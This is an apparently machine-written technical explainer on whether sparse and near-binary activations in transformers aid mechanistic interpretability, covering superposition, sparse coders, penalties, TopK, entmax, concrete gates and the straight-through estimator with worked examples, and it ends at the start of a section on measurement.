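# Sparse and near-binary activations in transformers, and whether they make models easier to interpret

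## What sparse and near-binary activations are

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind language models such as those in ChatGPT and Claude. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes while processing a text. They change with every input, whereas the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed after training. An activation pattern is sparse when only a small share of its values is non-zero on any one input. An activation is near-binary when it is nearly always close to one of two levels, off or on. A pattern can have either property without the other.

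Interest in sparse and near-binary activations comes largely from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) compare a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. To understand a line of code, a reader has to know what its variables stand for. If most variables were zero at any moment and the rest were either true or false, the program should be easier to read. Researchers have to test experimentally whether a transformer can work this way and whether it is then easier to interpret.

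### One token through a transformer layer

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, the list has 768 entries. This list is the start of the token's residual stream. Each layer computes two updates, one from attention and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and adds them to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as follows, leaving out the normalisation steps:

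$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Each layer only adds to the state, so the final state is the sum of the initial list and the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks. Researchers can therefore analyze the computation one contribution at a time.

Attention moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score between the current token and an earlier one is the dot product of the current token's query and the earlier token's key, divided by the square root of their dimension. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head adds up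 the tokens' values using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream. In exact arithmetic, softmax never produces a weight of zero, so ordinary attention can only be approximately sparse.

The MLP works on each token separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

In GPT-2 small, $W_1$ expands the 768 input numbers to 3,072, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each of these separately, and $W_2$ brings them back to 768. The 3,072 coordinates are the neurons, and their values after $\sigma$ are their activations. If $\sigma$ is ReLU, every negative number becomes exactly zero. GPT-2 instead uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that turns −3 into about −0.004, −1 into −0.16 and 3 into almost exactly 3. A GELU activation is therefore rarely exactly zero, so counting active neurons requires choosing a threshold. Many recent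 models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two linear functions of the input, one of them passed through $\sigma$. This product can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat each gated neuron as two units, one per sign.

It makes sense to ask about single neurons because $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. The coordinates of the residual stream have no such special status, since one could rotate the stream and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, which would change the stream's values but not the model's behaviour. This difference affects the size of circuits, which are small sets of components that suffice to reproduce a given behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that circuits of neuron activations were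 about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs (the same layer's values after $W_2$).

### Sparse, near-binary, or both

Eight neurons on one token are enough to show the difference.

| Pattern | Activations of eight neurons on one token |
|---|---|
| Dense and graded | 0.7, 1.2, 0.4, 2.1, 0.3, 0.9, 1.6, 0.8 |
| Sparse and graded | 0, 0, 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 3.1, 0 |
| Near-binary, not sparse | 1.0, 0, 0.9, 1.0, 0, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 |
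| Sparse and near-binary | 0, 0, 1.0, 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 0 |

Whether the pattern is sparse on a token depends only on that token's row, but whether a neuron is near-binary depends on its values across many tokens. The "on" level need not be 1 and may differ between neurons, as long as each neuron has a gap between its two levels.

Activations in real models can be very sparse without any sign of being near-binary. *BitSparse* (2026) reports the share of zeros in two models whose MLPs square the output of the ReLU. In a 162-million-parameter transformer, the share started near 50% and rose quickly during training to about 82%. In Nemotron-H-8B, a larger model that mixes attention with other kinds of layer, it averaged 93%. These figures don't measure whether the activations are near-binary. If anything, squaring makes them less so, since it turns values of 1 and 3 into 1 and 9.

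Activations that are near-binary but not sparse are harder to find than it seems. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) argues that certain neurons in GPT-2 small act as switches. One neuron in the last layer has an output above 0.1 on 78% of tokens, so it is not sparse. It belongs to a group of seven mostly-on neurons whose firing rate (the share of tokens on which a neuron is active) falls from 79% with the threshold at 0.01 to 51% at 0.5 and 23% at 1.0. A neuron with two clean levels would have much the same rate at any threshold between them. The pooled rate could hide different "on" levels in different neurons, but the steady decline looks more like a clear "off" state and a wide range of "on" values. Balogh calls this binary routing of continuous signals, but applying a threshold gives a binary result for any activation, whether or not the activation itself is near-binary.

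Attention links, whole heads and learned features can be sparse and near-binary, as neurons can. An attention link is the weight with which a head at one token draws on another token, and it can be zero or close to it. The "on" level varies because a head's weights at each token add up to one, so if only two links are on and they are equally strong, each gets 0.5. A whole head can also be off, usually because of a gate, which multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1. The gate's value is an activation if it depends on the input, while a gate that is the same for all inputs only determines whether the head is part of the model. Researchers can also train an additional network, called a sparse coder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many, and those features can be near-binary too. Sparse activations are different from sparse weights, since a model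 whose weights are mostly zero may still have dense activations.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one thing and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so no short label fits it. Such neurons are common in language models. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, typically as a fixed mixture of neurons, or a direction in the space of activations.

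In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen. They trained tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

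Features arranged this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along a neighbouring direction is cos 72°, about 0.31, even though the neighbouring feature is absent. A ReLU with a small negative bias removes that false reading. This stops working when several features are active together and the false readings add up, so the arrangement is useful only if features are rarely active.

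In this account, the features are sparse, but the neurons need not be. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a network with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Each active feature spreads over several neurons, so the share of neurons active at once can be much larger than the share of features. In the toy models, adding a training penalty on the total size of the hidden activations (an L1 penalty) removed superposition, and the networks then did their task less well.

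Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large models. Polysemantic neurons alone are weak evidence for it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that perfectly separate feature directions produce polysemantic neurons if they aren't aligned with individual neurons, and that polysemantic units also arise in networks with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Some of the apparent mixing may have little to do with meaning. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), most of the neurons that fire for both the financial and the river sense of "bank" encode the word form.

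How polysemantic a neuron looks also depends on how strongly it fires. In the toy models, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for a few others, so their strongest activations reflected only the main feature and their weaker ones reflected a mix. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. Judged by their strongest activations, neurons were about as monosemantic as a sparse coder's features, but they scored noticeably worse when activations were sampled from the whole range. Counting only strong activations as "on" may therefore make a neuron look more monosemantic than it is, if the weaker activations still affect the output.

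### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions and not neurons, one can try to find them after training. A sparse autoencoder does this by rebuilding a layer's activations $h$ from a much longer list of feature activations $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}$$

Training minimises the squared error between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ plus an L1 penalty on $z$. The penalty drives most entries of $z$ to zero. Some versions replace it with TopK, which keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the direction of one feature. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

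A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

An autoencoder represents what is present at one point in a model, while a transcoder replaces a step of the model's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature in GPT-2 small whose strongest inputs are the tokens "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of mostly Polish surnames. The direct effect of one transcoder feature on a later one is the first feature's activation, which varies with the input, times a dot product of two fixed vectors. Because the dot product is the same for every input, researchers can read some connections directly from the weights.

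The features of a sparse coder are one possible description of a layer, and another training run may give a different one. Barez and colleagues note that often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features recur when only the random starting point changes. The features are also less distinct from neurons than the field long assumed. Across 13 open transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that close to half of the active features in late layers were near-copies of single MLP neurons, and that these features were also the most likely to recur across training runs.

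### Two hopes and a rival expectation

One hope behind this work is that sparse activations leave fewer terms to explain. An MLP's output is a sum with one term per active neuron, plus a constant. For one token at one layer of GPT-2 small, there are 3,072 neuron terms if every neuron is active and about 30 if one in a hundred is. But having fewer terms only helps if each can be understood individually. Thirty polysemantic neurons, which each respond to several unrelated things, could be harder to explain than three hundred neurons that each respond to one.

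The other hope is that near-binary activations would leave less to explain about how strongly a neuron fires. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined a neuron in a small model of children's-style stories, in which about 98% of the weights are zero. Before the GELU, the neuron's value peaks between 3.5 and 3.9 on verbs such as "announced", "whispered" and "said", and drops to around −7 on "is" and "are". The GELU brings the negative values close to zero but preserves the differences among the positive ones. "Fires on speech verbs" is a fair description of when the neuron is on, but it doesn't explain why the value is 3.9 on one token and lower on another. Checking the input weights one at a time, the researchers found some that raise the value on speech verbs, some that lower it on "thought" and "believed",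 and some that depend on commas and full stops, all of which combine into a single number. If the neuron could only be off or on, a label that picked out the right tokens would leave nothing about its strength to explain. With this aim, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) built sparse coders whose active features all have the value 1, described in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*.

The rival expectation is that information a constraint removes from one part of a model will reappear in another. Balogh found that on/off patterns predict whether a token needs the MLP's nonlinear processing as well as the full activations do (79.2% accuracy against 78.8%), but they explain only 22% of the variation in how large a correction the MLP makes, compared with 36% for the full activations. If the model uses that extra information, training it under an on/off constraint is likely to move the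 information elsewhere. Quirke and colleagues suspect this happens in their own coders, and write that polysemanticity "gets pushed somewhere else" when one tries to remove it. Elhage and colleagues had a similar worry about softmax linear units, an activation function meant to make neurons sparser and clearer. They worried that it may have hidden some features in small values that a later step scales up again.

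Bricken and colleagues give a more basic reason for doubt. Their example is a model with one neuron that is strictly off or on, and four equally likely inputs, A to D, each followed by its own next token. The loss, as is usual for language models, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can assign the correct token a probability of 1 on A but only ⅓ on each of the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model can assign the correct token a probability of ½ on every input, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though it is binary and there is no superposition.

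A strong enough penalty on firing would reverse that preference, since the polysemantic neuron fires twice as often. However, the same researchers trained models in which exactly one neuron is active at a time, which fixes the amount of firing, and the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. Their argument depends on the loss, though. Sparse coders minimise squared error, which need not favour a polysemantic solution, so a constraint that fails on a model's own neurons may still work on a sparse coder's features.

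## How penalties, gates and rounding produce zeros and ones

Ordinary training doesn't favour a fixed "on" value, and a model with GELU neurons and softmax attention produces hardly any exact zeros. Researchers who want either property have to build it in. They can add a penalty on activations to the training loss, replace a function inside the model with one that outputs zeros, multiply signals by gates, or round values. They can work out mathematically which values each method can produce, but not whether those values will be easy to interpret.

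### L1 and L0 penalties

Suppose an activation would have the value $x$ without any constraint, and moving it to another value $a$ costs $(a-x)^2/2$. This cost is a simple stand-in for the harm to the model's task. An L1 penalty adds $\lambda|a|$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. For positive $a$, the slope of the total cost is $a - x + \lambda$, which reaches zero at $a = x - \lambda$. If $x$ is positive but smaller than $\lambda$, the total cost rises in both directions from zero, so zero is the best value. Negative values work the same way, and the general solution, known as soft thresholding, is

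$$a = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\max(|x| - \lambda,\ 0)$$

An L0 penalty instead adds a flat cost of $\lambda$ for any non-zero value. The activation can stay at $x$ and incur $\lambda$, or go to zero and incur $x^2/2$, and no other value is better than both. The best choice is therefore to keep $x$ unchanged if $|x|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ and to set it to zero otherwise. This is hard thresholding. With $\lambda = 1$, the two rules give:

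| Unconstrained value | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an L1 penalty | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| With an L0 penalty | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |

Both penalties make zeros, and neither makes ones. Values of 3 and 5 are still two units apart after either penalty.

To produce ones, a penalty has to be larger for values between 0 and 1 than at either end. For example, let $a$ range from 0 to 1 and add $\lambda a(1-a)$, which is largest at ½. If $\lambda$ is above ½, the total loss curves downwards over the whole interval, so its minimum is at 0 if $x$ is below ½ and at 1 if $x$ is above ½. This makes the activation binary but not necessarily sparse, because it will be 1 on most tokens if $x$ is above ½ on most tokens.

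The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations that stay nonzero. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) contrasts it with the L0 penalty, which does not. Training can also reduce the L1 penalty without switching anything off, because halving an activation and doubling the weights that multiply it halves its penalty but leaves the model's output unchanged. Sparse autoencoders usually prevent this by fixing the length of each feature's output direction. In some of its L1 baselines, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) multiplied the penalty by that length instead.

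The L0 penalty counts non-zero activations, so a model can't lower it by rescaling them. But gradient descent can't use this penalty directly. The penalty is flat except for a jump at zero, so its slope doesn't show which activations to turn off.

### TopK

TopK needs no penalty, because it limits the number of active values directly. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes small five-layer language models with this MLP:

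$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x))$$

The output therefore has at most K neuron terms. "TopK transformer" is a clearer name for such a model, since "sparse transformer" usually refers to sparse attention.

TopK outputs the list closest to the original ReLU activations among all lists with at most K non-zero entries. It therefore acts like hard thresholding, except that the threshold changes from token to token. With K = 2, activations of 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4 on one token become 3.0, 1.2, 0 and 0, while activations of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on another become 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0. Because TopK limits how many neurons can be on without setting a minimum activation, it turns off a neuron at 0.9 on the first token but keeps one at 0.3 on the second.

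The values that survive TopK are still graded. Quirke and colleagues add a step that replaces every positive value with 1. In the example, both tokens then have the same code, 1, 1, 0, 0, although the first token's activations were several times stronger. Shabalin and Piotrowski do something similar with the neurons of ordinary gated MLPs, which were not trained to be binary. They recommend using TopK with K of about 50 to turn the graded activations into on/off values.

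### Sparsemax and entmax

An L1 penalty on softmax attention weights has no effect because the weights are positive and add up to one, so their L1 norm is always one. Other penalties can make the weights very uneven, but naive ones leave small non-zero weights through which information still flows, as Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. To get exact zeros, researchers have to change the softmax or add a step after it.

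Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement. Sparsemax takes a list of scores $z$ and returns the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to one. The solution is again soft thresholding:

$$p_i = \max(z_i - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here the threshold $\tau$ is the number that makes the weights add up to one. With scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, keeping all three would give $\tau$ = (1.9 − 1)/3 = 0.3, but 0.1 is below that threshold. Keeping only the top two gives $\tau$ = (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4. Both of those scores are above 0.4 and the third is below it, so the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

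Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, placed softmax and sparsemax in one family, called entmax:

$$p_i = \max\big((\alpha - 1)z_i - \tau,\ 0\big)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

Sparsemax is the case $\alpha = 2$, softmax is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and every $\alpha$ above 1 can give exact zeros. The table shows $\alpha = 1.5$, for which Peters and colleagues found an exact algorithm.

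| Scores | Softmax | Entmax, α = 1.5 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83, 0.17, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.45, 0.37, 0.18 | 0.53, 0.39, 0.08 | 0.60, 0.40, 0 |

Entmax makes attention sparse, but it gives a token a weight of exactly 1 only when that token's score exceeds every other score by at least $1/(\alpha-1)$, which is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for $\alpha = 1.5$. Otherwise, two or more tokens get fractional weights, and the attention is not near-binary.

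Unlike TopK, entmax doesn't fix how many tokens get nonzero weight. A token contributes only if its scaled score is above a threshold (*EntmaxKV*, 2026), and that threshold depends on all the scores. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) derives the gradient with respect to $\alpha$, so training can also set the degree of sparsity.

Exact zeros can also keep extra tokens from diluting attention as the text gets longer. If a fourth token with a score of 0 is added to the scores 2, 1, 0, the largest softmax weight falls from 0.67 to 0.61, while the nonzero entmax weights stay at 0.83 and 0.17. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, prove that an extra token always takes weight from the others under softmax, but takes none under entmax if its score is low enough. They also show that entmax with fixed settings can end up ignoring tokens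 that matter, because the spread between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the length of the text. They counter this by letting each head learn how to rescale its scores.

Sparse attention can reduce accuracy. On a word-inflection task with plenty of training data, Peters and colleagues' models with an ordinary softmax output were 93.2% accurate with softmax attention, 92.3% with $\alpha = 1.5$ and 91.0% with sparsemax. Peters and colleagues say that sparse attention does not reduce accuracy, and their results on this task mostly support that for models with a sparse output layer. The models were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer.

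Entmax also can't turn a head off, because the weights at each token add up to one and so at least one link is always active. TopK attention has the same limit, even with K = 1. Draye and colleagues remove this limit by putting a gate on every link. The gate for query $q_i$ and key $k_j$ is 1 with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$ and 0 otherwise, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The head multiplies each ordinary softmax weight by its gate, so it adds nothing at a token where all the gates are 0. A gate of 1 leaves the softmax weight unchanged, so the remaining weights are still graded.

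### Sigmoid gates

The simplest trainable gate is a sigmoid, $g = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, which turns any number $a$ into a value between 0 and 1. It approaches these limits but never reaches them. For example, $a = 5$ gives 0.993 and $a = -5$ gives 0.007. Its slope is $g(1-g)$, which is 0.25 at $a = 0$ but only about 0.007 at $a = 5$. A gate that gets near 0 or 1 therefore tends to stay there, but the sigmoid alone does not push gates toward those values.

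Raiman and Sidor (2015), in *Occam's Gates*, tried to make such gates sparse with an L1 penalty. They worked with recurrent networks that read text word by word, and put a gate on each incoming word:

$$J^* = J + \lambda \sum_i g_i$$

$J$ is the ordinary training loss, and because the gates are never negative, their L1 norm is just their sum. If the penalty is applied at full strength from the start, it can close every gate before the network learns which words are useful. Raiman and Sidor therefore raised $\lambda$ gradually. Compared with a constant penalty, a linear increase improved sentiment classification by 1% and recall on paraphrase detection by 7%.

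They also presented the gates as a way to see what the network uses. In one example, a network that answers questions about short stories highlights the relevant sentences and the words for places within them. However, the training data marked which sentences were relevant, and the loss trained the sentence gates to match those labels. Only the word gates got their pattern from the penalty, so they are the better evidence that sparse gates reveal what a network relies on.

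The L1 penalty can leave a gate partly open. Suppose setting a component's gate to $g$ raises the task loss by $b(1-g)^2$, so that removing the component entirely raises it by $b$. With an added penalty of $\lambda g$, the total is smallest at $g = 1 - \lambda/(2b)$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 1.5$, the best gate is two-thirds open.

A target for average activity has a similar weakness. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) wanted each gate to be open on about 10% of inputs and penalised departures from an average value of 0.1. A gate can meet that target by being at 1 on a tenth of the inputs or by staying at 0.1 on all of them, and their sigmoid gates tended to stay near 0.1.

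To fix this, they added noise to the sigmoid's input during training. If the noise shifts the input by 1 in either direction, a gate with an input of 0 swings between 0.27 and 0.73, while a gate with an input of 5 only moves between 0.982 and 0.998. Later layers get a reliable signal only from gates close to 0 or 1, so minimising the training loss pushes gates towards those values.

### Binary concrete and hard concrete gates

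The binary concrete gate, also known as a Gumbel-softmax gate, builds the noise into the gate's definition. Training draws a random number $u$ evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right)$$

The learned number is $\log\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is unrelated to entmax's $\alpha$. If a hard step replaced the outer sigmoid, the gate would be 1 with probability $\sigma(\log\alpha)$ and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid smooths that step, and the temperature $\beta$ sets how much. A higher temperature gives smoother gradients but a poorer match to real on/off choices, as *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes. The randomness enters only through $u$, so $s$ is an ordinary differentiable function of $\log\alpha$. But $s$ is never exactly 0 or 1, so a nominally closed gate still lets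 a little through.

Louizos and colleagues fixed this by stretching $s$ beyond both ends of the interval and then clipping it:

$$\bar{s} = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$$

The result $z$ is the hard concrete gate. They used $\beta = 2/3$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$, so $\bar{s}$ is $1.2s - 0.1$. Any $s$ below 1/12 gives a gate of exactly 0, and any $s$ above 11/12 gives exactly 1. The chances of these two outcomes are

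$$P(z=0) = \sigma(-1.6 - \log\alpha), \qquad P(z=1) = \sigma(\log\alpha - 1.6)$$

where 1.6 is the temperature times the logarithm of 11. The probability that a gate is not zero is now a smooth function of $\log\alpha$, and this is what makes an L0 penalty trainable. Instead of counting non-zero gates, the loss adds up their probabilities of being non-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = \sum_j \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha_j - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

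After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and set each gate to $\min(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,\sigma(\log\alpha) - 0.1))$.

| log α | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 | Gate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0 |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7% | 58% | 35% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1% | 19% | 80% | 1 |

The formula alone doesn't guarantee a binary gate. At $\log\alpha = 0$, the gate takes intermediate values two-thirds of the time during training and is 0.5 afterward. After training, the gate is exactly 0 only if $\log\alpha$ is below about −2.4, and exactly 1 only if it is above about 2.4.

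Training usually takes it there. The task cost $b(1-g)^2$ from the sigmoid gate shows why. With a penalty weight of 1, the expected total cost of a hard concrete gate is:

| Cost of losing the component, b | Always closed | log α = −3 | log α = 0 | log α = 3 | Always open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

For the component with $b = 1.5$, the best gate is fully open, whereas the L1 penalty left it two-thirds open. At $\log\alpha = 0$ the gate is non-zero 83% of the time, so it incurs 83% of the full penalty, yet the signal it passes is very noisy and only half strength on average. Opening the gate fully adds just 0.17 to the penalty and removes the noise. For the component with $b = 0.5$, the best gate is closed.

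With the same numbers, the outcome can depend on where a gate starts. When $b = 1.5$, the objective is higher at $\log\alpha = -3$ than with the gate always closed, so gradient descent from there closes the gate, even though opening it would lower the objective further.

The polarisation also occurs in practice. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) put hard concrete gates on the attention heads of a translation model to find out which heads could be removed. The gates ended up almost completely closed or completely open, though the loss did not explicitly reward open gates. Voita and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which they say keeps gates away from middle values. They then set each gate to 0 or 1, whichever was more probable. In *Structured Pruning of BERT-based Question Answering Models*, McCarley, Chakravarti and Sil (2019) also used a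 threshold to fix the final gates, on both attention heads and MLP neurons. Some of the zeros and ones in such results therefore come from rounding after training.

The gates in all three studies are the same for every input, so the activation of a neuron behind an open gate is as graded as before. For an activation to be near-binary, the gate has to depend on the input, and the model has to use the gate's value directly instead of multiplying it by a graded signal.

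### Rounding and the straight-through estimator

Rounding guarantees that every activation is 0 or 1, because the function outputs 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. A small change in a weight almost never changes the output, so ordinary gradient descent has no useful gradient for adjusting the weight.

The straight-through estimator uses the rounded value when the network computes its output, and a made-up slope when the error signal travels back. If $a$ is the input, $h$ the rounded output and $L$ the loss, the update uses

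$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,\mu'(a)$$

where $\mu$ is a smoother substitute for the step. Bengio and colleagues, who gave the method its name, trace it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who used the identity function as the substitute, so that $\mu'(a) = 1$. Suppose the input is −0.2, so the unit is off, and the loss would fall if it were on, with a slope of −1. A step of size 0.5 moves the input to 0.3, and the unit turns on.

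The straight-through estimator can also push a unit in the wrong direction. For example, a unit might output $h = 1$ with probability 0.4 and $h = 0$ otherwise, with a loss of $(h - 0.45)^2$. The loss is 0.2025 when the unit is off and 0.3025 when it is on, so the average loss rises with the firing probability at a slope of +0.1, and the unit should fire less often. The estimator instead uses the slope of the loss with respect to $h$ at whichever value occurred, which is −0.9 when the unit is off and +1.1 when it is on. The average is 0.6 × (−0.9) + 0.4 × 1.1 = −0.1, so training makes the unit fire more often.

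The error arises because the straight-through estimator treats the loss as a straight line between off and on. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) explains that the estimator is an unbiased estimate of a first-order approximation to the true gradient, so it is exact only if the loss is linear. The update can have the wrong sign even without randomness. *AAC* (2026), a paper on shortest-path search, constructs a choice between two options in which the smooth objective has a slope of +3 but the straight-through update is −3.

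In *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) studied a two-layer network with on/off units and normally distributed inputs. They proved that the average straight-through update reduces the loss if $\mu$ is a ReLU or a ReLU capped at 1. If $\mu$ is the identity function, training can become unstable near some minima. In image-recognition experiments with deeper networks, the plain ReLU could also drive training away from good solutions, and the capped version worked best.

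The proof applies to average updates with unlimited data. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such results don't establish how well a network trained on a finite sample performs on new data. These results also don't cover the sigmoid-based substitute that Quirke and colleagues use in their binary sparse coders.

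Even so, the method often works. Bengio and colleagues used several kinds of gate to control 2,000 hidden units in a network that classified handwritten digits. Straight-through gates had the lowest test error, 1.39%, compared with 1.60% for ordinary ReLU gates. They got better results with the identity function than with the sigmoid's slope, although the later theory might suggest the reverse. This makes it hard to recommend one substitute for every network.

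### Dead units, instability and collapse

A unit that is never active usually receives no gradient, so it can't learn to become active. This affects ReLU neurons whose inputs are always negative and neurons that TopK never selects. Bengio and colleagues noticed that active units can drift into this state by chance and rarely get out. They proposed raising a unit's bias whenever its firing rate fell below a target.

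The problem gets worse with more units and a smaller K. The widest TopK transformers in *Sparse Transformer* have 16,384 neurons per layer. With K = 8, each neuron would fire on about one token in 2,048 even if all of them fired equally often. Every 1,000 steps, training gave new random weights to any neuron that fired on fewer than five tokens in a million. Even with these resets, the share of dead neurons rose in models with more than 4,096 neurons per layer, especially at small K, though it was negligible in narrower models.

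*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used a more effective remedy for dead features in TopK autoencoders, an additional loss term that trains them to reconstruct what the active features miss. This gives the dead features a gradient again, and almost none remained by the end of training.

Binary features are harder to train than graded ones. When Quirke and colleagues trained binary sparse autoencoders with Adam, a standard optimiser, nearly all the features fell out of use. They avoided this by switching optimisers. Gumbel-softmax gradients could improve reconstruction but sometimes made training unstable when combined with TopK, so they divided the features into K equal groups and kept the largest value in each. This makes training more stable, but two features in the same group can never be active together, even when both fit the token.

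These failures matter for interpretation as well as for performance. A coder that relies on a few features can still have the required number of ones on every token, so counting the ones would not reveal the problem.

### Why an active unit can still have several meanings

Every method described here acts on the values of activations or on how often they are non-zero, but none takes account of which inputs turn a unit on. Suppose one binary unit fires on the names of months and another on closing brackets in computer code. Then suppose they are rearranged so that one fires on January to June and on round brackets, and the other on July to December and on square brackets. If these four groups of inputs are equally common, each unit is on as often as before, and every token has the same number of ones. The L1 and L0 penalties don't change and the TopK limit still holds, but both units are now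 polysemantic.

Only the task loss can favour the original arrangement, and it doesn't always do so. Bricken and colleagues' example of a binary neuron showed that next-token prediction can reward a polysemantic unit. Squared error is often better at favouring separate features. Suppose months and brackets correspond to two perpendicular directions of length 1 in a layer's activations. A binary feature that fires only on months can reproduce the month direction exactly. One that fires equally often on months and brackets has a single output direction for both. The error is smallest when that direction is the average of the two, but the squared error is still 0.5 every time the feature fires. Minimising reconstruction error therefore favours separate features in a sparse coder, whether they are binary or graded.

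Forcing features to be binary can make them polysemantic. Suppose the layer represents months with a strength of 1 on some tokens and 3 on others. A graded feature can match both. If the two strengths are equally common, the best single binary feature has an output of length 2 and is wrong by 1 every time. The coder can remove that error by adding a second feature that fires only on the stronger tokens, but this feature would represent an amount rather than a new property of the text. If features are scarce, sharing one such correction among several properties would use fewer of them, and the shared feature would be polysemantic even though its only values are 0 and 1.

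## How sparsity, binarity and interpretability are measured

Sparsity, binarity and interpretability need separate measures because a unit can be sparse and binary and still have several meanings. Each measure involves choices that can change the result, and a model can score well on interpretability measures without being understandable.

### Counting active values

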